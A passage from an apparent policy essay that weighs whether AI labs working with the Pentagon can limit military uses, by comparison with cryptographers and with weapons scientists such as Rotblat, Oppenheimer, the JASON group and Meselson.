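The 1978 Senate inquiry supports Grubbs only in part. It found that the NSA had neither harassed researchers nor pressed the National Science Foundation to refuse them grants, though the foundation had agreed to let the agency help review proposals. But the committee also thought that vague rules alone were discouraging good research. The rules were vague again in December 2026.

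As in the Mythos talks, Anthropic's influence came from its research and did not depend on a defence contract. The discussions had been going on since the summer, while the Pentagon was removing Claude from its networks.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Outsiders could examine published cryptographic algorithms. They spent years looking for a trapdoor in DES, and two of them found the problem with Dual_EC_DRBG within about a year of its approval, long before any leak. Outsiders cannot examine Claude Gov or OpenAI's classified deployment in the same way, so a concession in AI can stay hidden longer, and a company that made none would find it harder to prove that it had made none.

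Cryptographers can also measure some of what they give up. Shortening a key by eight bits, for example, divides the number of keys an attacker must try by 256. AI labs have no similar measure for replacing a flat ban on surveillance with one that applies "consistent with applicable laws", or for training a model to refuse less.

The agencies also want different things from cryptography and AI suppliers. With Clipper and Dual_EC_DRBG, the NSA wanted access to products that other people used, so ordinary users could resist by choosing different ones. The Pentagon wants AI for its own use, so someone in another country whose phone records an analyst feeds into a model can't protect themselves by switching to a different AI product.

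Open alternatives such as PGP helped to defeat Clipper by giving the public a way to do without the government's chip. In AI, open alternatives could instead help government agencies do without the labs, because an agency can run a capable model with downloadable weights on its own computers and remove any safeguards it dislikes. Such models may not match the best commercial ones, but as they improve, a careful supplier has less to withhold.

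## What weapons scientists achieved from inside and outside

Weapons scientists, unlike most cryptographers, made things that only governments would use, so their choices were closer to those of a lab that supplies the Pentagon. Many also believed somebody worse might build the weapon if they did not. For each case, we need to know whether the scientist was replaceable, what influence they gained by taking part or refusing, and how the work changed the people who did it.

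### The race against a German bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began with a version of the careful supplier's argument. In *The Franck Report*, a secret memorandum, seven of the project's scientists (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) explained that they had worked so fast because they feared Germany had the skill to make such a weapon and would use it "without any moral constraints".

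The scientists' fear of a German bomb was reasonable but, for most of the project, out of date. German officials had decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale bomb programme, but the scientists had no way to check this, and American intelligence officers found good evidence of it only in November 1944.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined the Manhattan Project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. *Rotblat Account* describes how that reason weakened during 1944. In March, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. The work was also taking so long that Germany seemed unlikely to finish first. When Rotblat learned late in the year that the Germans had given up their bomb project, he asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

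Security officers had a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. The intelligence chief conceded the file was worthless, but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was going. The official reason for his departure was worry about his wife in Poland. His departure therefore couldn't persuade anybody else. The first test took place about seven months later, and nothing suggests his absence delayed it.

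Rotblat learned his colleagues' reasons for staying from conversations before and long after he left. The most common was curiosity; these scientists wanted to see whether the bomb worked before they debated its use. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and planned to discuss how to control it after the war. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought all these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide.

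The scientists who were curious to see the test planned to speak up only afterward, and they may not have noticed that they would then have the least bargaining power. The government needed them most before the bomb worked.

*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history of the hydrogen bomb decision, found that almost no scientist challenged the atomic bomb's development before Germany's defeat. By then, the project, which began out of fear of the Nazis, had "taken on a larger momentum", and its leaders were already recommending more powerful weapons for after the war.

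Rotblat moved into medical physics and helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. He shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. His later influence came partly from his time inside the project, because he had learned about the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos, its weapons laboratory, years before the public did. But forty years after leaving, he wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation.

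### The Franck Report

Seven scientists who had stayed on the Manhattan Project tried to influence how the government used the bomb. Their Franck Report of June 1945 proposed showing it to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island. The report did not rule out using the bomb on Japan afterwards, if the United Nations and the American public approved.

The Franck Report mostly warned of a nuclear arms race. It argued that a larger stockpile wouldn't make the United States safe, since an enemy who feared being outgunned might strike first. Foreign physicists already knew the basic science, so even with secrecy, the report estimated, other nations might catch up in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

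They also argued that, even if a race was inevitable, the United States should delay revealing that the bomb worked, because it would need another five or six years to build a substantial stockpile.

None of this changed the decision. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) recounts that James Franck, who led the group, took the report to Washington, where an aide falsely told him that the secretary of war was out of town. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, attached a note criticising it for ignoring the lives that the bomb might save. The committee advising the secretary had already recommended on 1 June that the bomb be used without warning. Its four scientific advisers, including Compton, soon reported that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Eugene Rabinowitch, the report's main author, remembered feeling surrounded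 by "a kind of soundproof wall".

The advisers who had access, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, gave the opposite advice. A government can choose which insiders to listen to, and the others gain little influence by participating. The dissenters had more success with the public. Members of their group helped start the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which published a censored version of the report in 1946.

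### The hydrogen bomb

Four years later, after the Soviet atomic test, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, asked its scientific advisers whether to make an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, were the scientists with the best access, and they were the ones who objected.

In 1949, all eight members at a meeting of the General Advisory Committee advised against developing the hydrogen bomb. They gave it a better than even chance of working within five years, but objected that its explosive power had no limit, so using it would kill vast numbers of civilians. Six members wanted the United States to promise never to build one. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, preferred to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it, and thought existing instruments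 would probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

To people who said that the Soviets would build the hydrogen bomb anyway, both groups replied that America's atomic bombs were already enough for retaliation, so the country could safely hold back, like a team with a long lead in the race model. The advisers were not pacifists, and in the same report they recommended studying how to produce more bomb material and doing more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

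President Truman decided in January 1950 to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. The physicist Edward Teller, its most consistent supporter, had told Fermi in 1945 that if it was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it". The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955. Teller seems to have been right that both countries would get one, but that doesn't settle whether the United States had to hurry. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's advice had been basically correct. He thought the country could have waited, because its largest atomic bombs would have deterred an attack while it caught up with any Soviet hydrogen bomb.

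Individual refusals did not last long. Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, declined to work on the hydrogen bomb in 1949 but joined after the Korean War began. He later explained that somebody else would have done the work, and that at Los Alamos he might still be a force for disarmament. He also said he sometimes wished he were a more consistent idealist. In Bernard Williams's thought experiment, an older chemist uses a similar argument to persuade George to take a weapons research job. Bethe later helped with the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, but as a government adviser, a role he might have had without working on the hydrogen bomb.

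Oppenheimer stopped resisting the hydrogen bomb when Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better design in 1951. He called the design "technically so sweet" that there was no arguing with it. Galison and Bernstein warn against sorting the scientists into fixed camps of supporters and opponents. Fermi, for example, supported the weapon during the war, opposed it late in 1945, urged work on it from 1947 and opposed it again in 1949.

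In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance, which ended his career as an adviser. Its formal reasons were his character and his past associations with communists, and he had lied to security officers. But his accusers also used his advice on the hydrogen bomb against him, and other advisers could see that they might be punished for unwelcome advice. The Pentagon's case against Anthropic similarly mixed real questions of trust with resentment of the company's views. People and companies whose access depends on a clearance or a contract are most likely to lose it when they disagree with the government.

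### The JASON advisers in Vietnam

JASON is a group of academic scientists who spend part of each summer working on problems for the Pentagon. At a party in 1966, some members heard a military adviser to President Johnson suggest using a nuclear weapon in Vietnam now and then, "just to keep the other side guessing", as Dyson (2003) recalled in *What is JASON?*. They couldn't tell whether he was joking, so the physicist Freeman Dyson and three colleagues decided to work out what would happen if the United States did so.

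The four scientists deliberately left moral arguments out of their analysis. Steven Weinberg, one of the four, explains in *What is JASON?* that such arguments would have made the analysis look biased, and that officials would have thought their own moral judgement as good as the scientists'. He admitted that the group had expected its conclusions from the start, and that he wouldn't have helped if he had expected different ones. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2014) observes in *Would nukes have helped in Vietnam?* that the group was not neutral, but that neutrality and objectivity are different things.

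The calculations in Dyson, Gomer and colleagues (1967), in *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, made nuclear weapons look surprisingly weak:

- In war games against massed armies, each strike caused about 100 enemy casualties. Vietnamese forces moved in small groups under trees, so the real figure would be lower.
- One nuclear weapon did the work of about 12 ordinary attack flights. Replacing the bombing of North Vietnam would have taken about 3,000 nuclear weapons a year.
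- Nuclear blasts could block forest trails with fallen trees, but work crews could reopen most routes in about a month, and "a tree can only be blown down once".
- American forces were crowded into 14 bases. If the Soviet Union or China gave the guerrillas about 100 weapons, each somewhat smaller than the Hiroshima bomb, a coordinated attack could destroy the American ability to fight in Vietnam.

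Nobody knows how much the study mattered. Dyson said it "disappeared from sight". Seymour Deitchman, an analyst who worked with JASON that summer, was more confident that it had an effect. He says in *An Insider's Account* that he often heard casual talk about nuclear weapons before the study and none when he returned to the Pentagon that autumn. He inferred that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had put a stop to it. But commanders considered nuclear options again in 1968, when North Vietnamese troops besieged the American base at Khe Sanh. Dyson and colleagues also wrote that most military experts already thought the political harm from using nuclear weapons would outweigh the gains, so the study probably strengthened the prevailing view.

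The war's critics were much less pleased that JASON, in the same summer's work, proposed an electronic barrier of mines and sensors across the routes that carried soldiers and supplies south. McNamara wanted an alternative to bombing North Vietnam, and the scientists also told him that the bombing had no measurable effect on the North's operations in the South. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Bombing as a Policy Tool in Vietnam* (1972) reports that the Pentagon's own history of the war credited this work with a "powerful and perhaps decisive influence" on his thinking.

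Deitchman recalled telling McNamara that the barrier had about a one in twenty chance of success. McNamara still went ahead, and his memorandum to President Johnson put the cost at about $1 billion. The army and marines never finished the section inside Vietnam. *Igloo White* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2004) describes how aircraft dropped some 20,000 sensors in Laos to pick up sound and vibrations from trucks, and how computers passed the trucks' locations to bombers. The scientists had hoped to give the government a substitute for bombing, but the system also gave it a better way to aim bombs, and air force commanders decided to use it in addition to their other strikes.

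Even the military benefit is disputed. The air force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 20,000 trucks in the dry season of 1970–71, more than the American embassy believed there were in all of North Vietnam. The sensors did help defend Khe Sanh, and Deitchman thought that they and conventional bombardment made nuclear weapons unnecessary there. If he was right, the barrier work may have done as much to keep nuclear weapons out of the war as the study written for that purpose.

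Other people could have built the sensors. McNamara was already looking for a barrier, after a Harvard law professor suggested one, but his senior commanders opposed the idea. Without JASON's prestige, he might have found it harder to overrule them. In Web of Stories' *Misconceptions about JASON in Vietnam*, Dyson attributes the barrier to a largely separate group called JASON East, but Deitchman, who worked on the barrier, remembered it as part of the same summer study.

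Secrecy made it hard for members to defend themselves. The title of the nuclear study became public but its contents did not, so the study looked like a plan for nuclear war. Steven Weinberg recounts in *Making the Case Against Calamity* that somebody wrote "Steven Weinberg, war criminal" in front of the house in Berkeley where he had lived. Science for the People reported that when protesters in Paris questioned the physicist Murray Gell-Mann about his Pentagon work, he replied, "I am not free to answer."

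Some members resigned, including the astrophysicist Edwin Salpeter, who wanted no association with a government behaving so badly. Dyson's wartime work for British bomber command had led him to the opposite conclusion, that "the worse it was the more I needed to talk to them". The weakness of his rule is that it would never give him a reason to leave, however badly the government behaved. Resigning kept Salpeter out of the war, but there is no sign that it changed how the war was fought.

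### MIT gives up its missile laboratory

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) faced this choice as an institution. Its Instrumentation Laboratory, founded by the engineer Charles Stark Draper, designed the guidance systems for the Apollo spacecraft and for the Polaris and Poseidon nuclear missiles. In 1969, students and some professors protested against the missile work. A university panel recommended keeping the laboratory and shifting it towards civilian research, but in 1970 MIT decided to separate from it. The laboratory became an independent non-profit company, the Draper Laboratory, in 1973.

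The company went on to design guidance for the Trident missiles that replaced Polaris and Poseidon. MIT's role was filled even more completely than Google's in Project Maven, which other contractors took over, because many of the same engineers carried on under a new owner. MIT no longer had direct responsibility for the missiles, but it had also given up any chance of steering the laboratory toward other work. That chance may have been small, since the laboratory's main customers wanted weapons and Draper himself opposed the change.

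MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory, which works on radar, air defence and other military technology, and so continued to do defence research. The separation settled a dispute on campus, and any wider effect must have come from the example it set for other universities.

### Biological weapons

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist, had far more success against germ weapons. While working for the US arms control agency in the summer of 1963, he visited the army's biological weapons centre, where an officer told him that germs were attractive because they cost much less than nuclear weapons. Meselson saw this as a reason to avoid them, because a rich country with nuclear weapons had little to gain from developing a cheap way to kill whole populations that poorer enemies could copy.

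In public, he made arguments that a general could accept. Humphrey and Meselson's *Preventing CBW* warned that the effects of germ weapons were highly uncertain. An attack meant to kill might kill very few people, while one meant only to sicken might kill many or start an epidemic. The paper also argued that limits on chemical and biological warfare would be hard to maintain once it began. Both sides can understand a rule of "no gas", but allowing some gas leads to disputes about how much, where and against whom.

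Meselson helped organise a petition to President Johnson that about 5,000 scientists signed. In 1969 Henry Kissinger, whom he knew from Harvard, became President Nixon's national security adviser and was willing to read his papers on the subject. That November Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the American stockpile destroyed.

Meselson benefited from having both access to government and independence from it. He had learned what the programme was for through government work, and he could reach the White House. He could also criticise policy in public without risking his living, because Harvard paid his salary and he had a career in molecular biology. Oppenheimer had more access but could do little once he lost it. Most of the petition's signatories were independent but had no contact like Kissinger. A company with a Pentagon contract would find it hard to combine access and independence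 as Meselson did, because its access depends on a customer it might offend by criticising policy.

Meselson had help in making the case against biological weapons. In 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army test site in Utah after a nerve gas trial, which made Congress and the public suspicious of the whole chemical and biological weapons programme. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had asked for a review, and other scientific advisers supported renunciation. The military had also never relied much on biological weapons. In 1949 Fermi and Rabi had argued that existing atomic bombs would be enough to respond to a hydrogen bomb, but Truman overruled them. A similar argument, that nuclear weapons made biological weapons unnecessary, succeeded twenty years later, probably because the government was giving up much less. Nixon might have made the same decision without Meselson, though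 perhaps later or with more exceptions.

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty did not provide for inspections. John Humphrey, a British immunologist who wrote the other half of *Preventing CBW*, had foreseen that compliance would be hard to verify, because a germ weapons factory need not look very different from one that makes vaccines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

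American restraint did not stop the Soviet biological weapons programme, and it may not even have reassured the Soviets. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. But if Meselson was right, the United States was better off without biological weapons whatever the Soviets did, because it could retaliate in other ways and did not want to teach other countries how to make them.

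Soviet biologists with doubts had no free press, independent university or legislature to turn to. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, had to defect to Britain in 1989 to expose the programme. Meselson was independent, but during the 1980s he still found the official Soviet explanation of the Sverdlovsk deaths, tainted meat, plausible. In 1992 he led a team to the city that found evidence proving the explanation wrong, and his independence let him correct his mistake publicly.

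### Comparing the cases

| Case | Could others replace them? | Effect on the weapon or war | Effect on the people or institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotblat leaves, 1944 | Apparently yes | None visible | Medical research and arms control |
| Franck Report, 1945 | Officials had other advisers | None on the decision to use the bomb | Some helped to start the *Bulletin* |
| Hydrogen bomb advice, 1949 | Other scientists were willing to build it | Truman overruled them | Several later helped; Oppenheimer lost his clearance |
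| JASON nuclear study, 1966–67 | Most experts already agreed with them | Nuclear talk may have faded sooner | Accusations they couldn't answer |
| JASON barrier, from 1966 | Probably, but with less prestige | Helped to aim bombs in Laos | Protests and resignations |
| MIT and Draper, 1970–73 | Yes, largely by the same staff | Missile work continued | MIT lost one laboratory and kept another |
| Meselson, 1963–69 | Partly; he had allies | Helped to end the American programme | Kept his independence |

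Withdrawing labour did not stop a weapon in any of these cases. Advice succeeded most clearly when the government was giving up something it didn't much want. That should worry a supplier who hopes access will win limits on uses the military cares about, but the cases are no more encouraging for one who hopes to stop those uses by leaving.

Seven cases are too few to establish how often either course works, and choosing famous ones skews the sample. Historians remember Rotblat partly because he later won a Nobel Prize. The table would not include a physicist who turned down a job at Los Alamos and spent the war teaching, or an engineer who persuaded a committee to drop a dangerous design early on. The JASON nuclear study could easily have stayed unknown too. The Pentagon released it only after a freedom of information request that took 19 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad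 Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*.

Secrecy probably hides more of what insiders do than of what outsiders do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 scientists try to change a policy from inside and 100 try from outside, and that a tenth of each group succeeds, giving 100 inside successes and ten outside ones. If 90 of the inside successes stay secret and all the outside ones become public, historians will find ten of each. A reader who knew how many people had tried would conclude that working outside was ten times as effective, even though both approaches worked equally well.

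Secrecy hides insiders' failures and harms as well, so we can't assume that their real record is better than it looks. The accounts that emerge often come from the participants, decades later. In 1998 Dyson remembered the adviser at the party saying it would be "fun" to drop a nuclear weapon once in a while, but by 2003 he remembered the man saying it "might be a good idea". Deitchman, who gave the most favourable account of the study's influence, warned readers that after nearly 40 years he could not guarantee that his memory was accurate.
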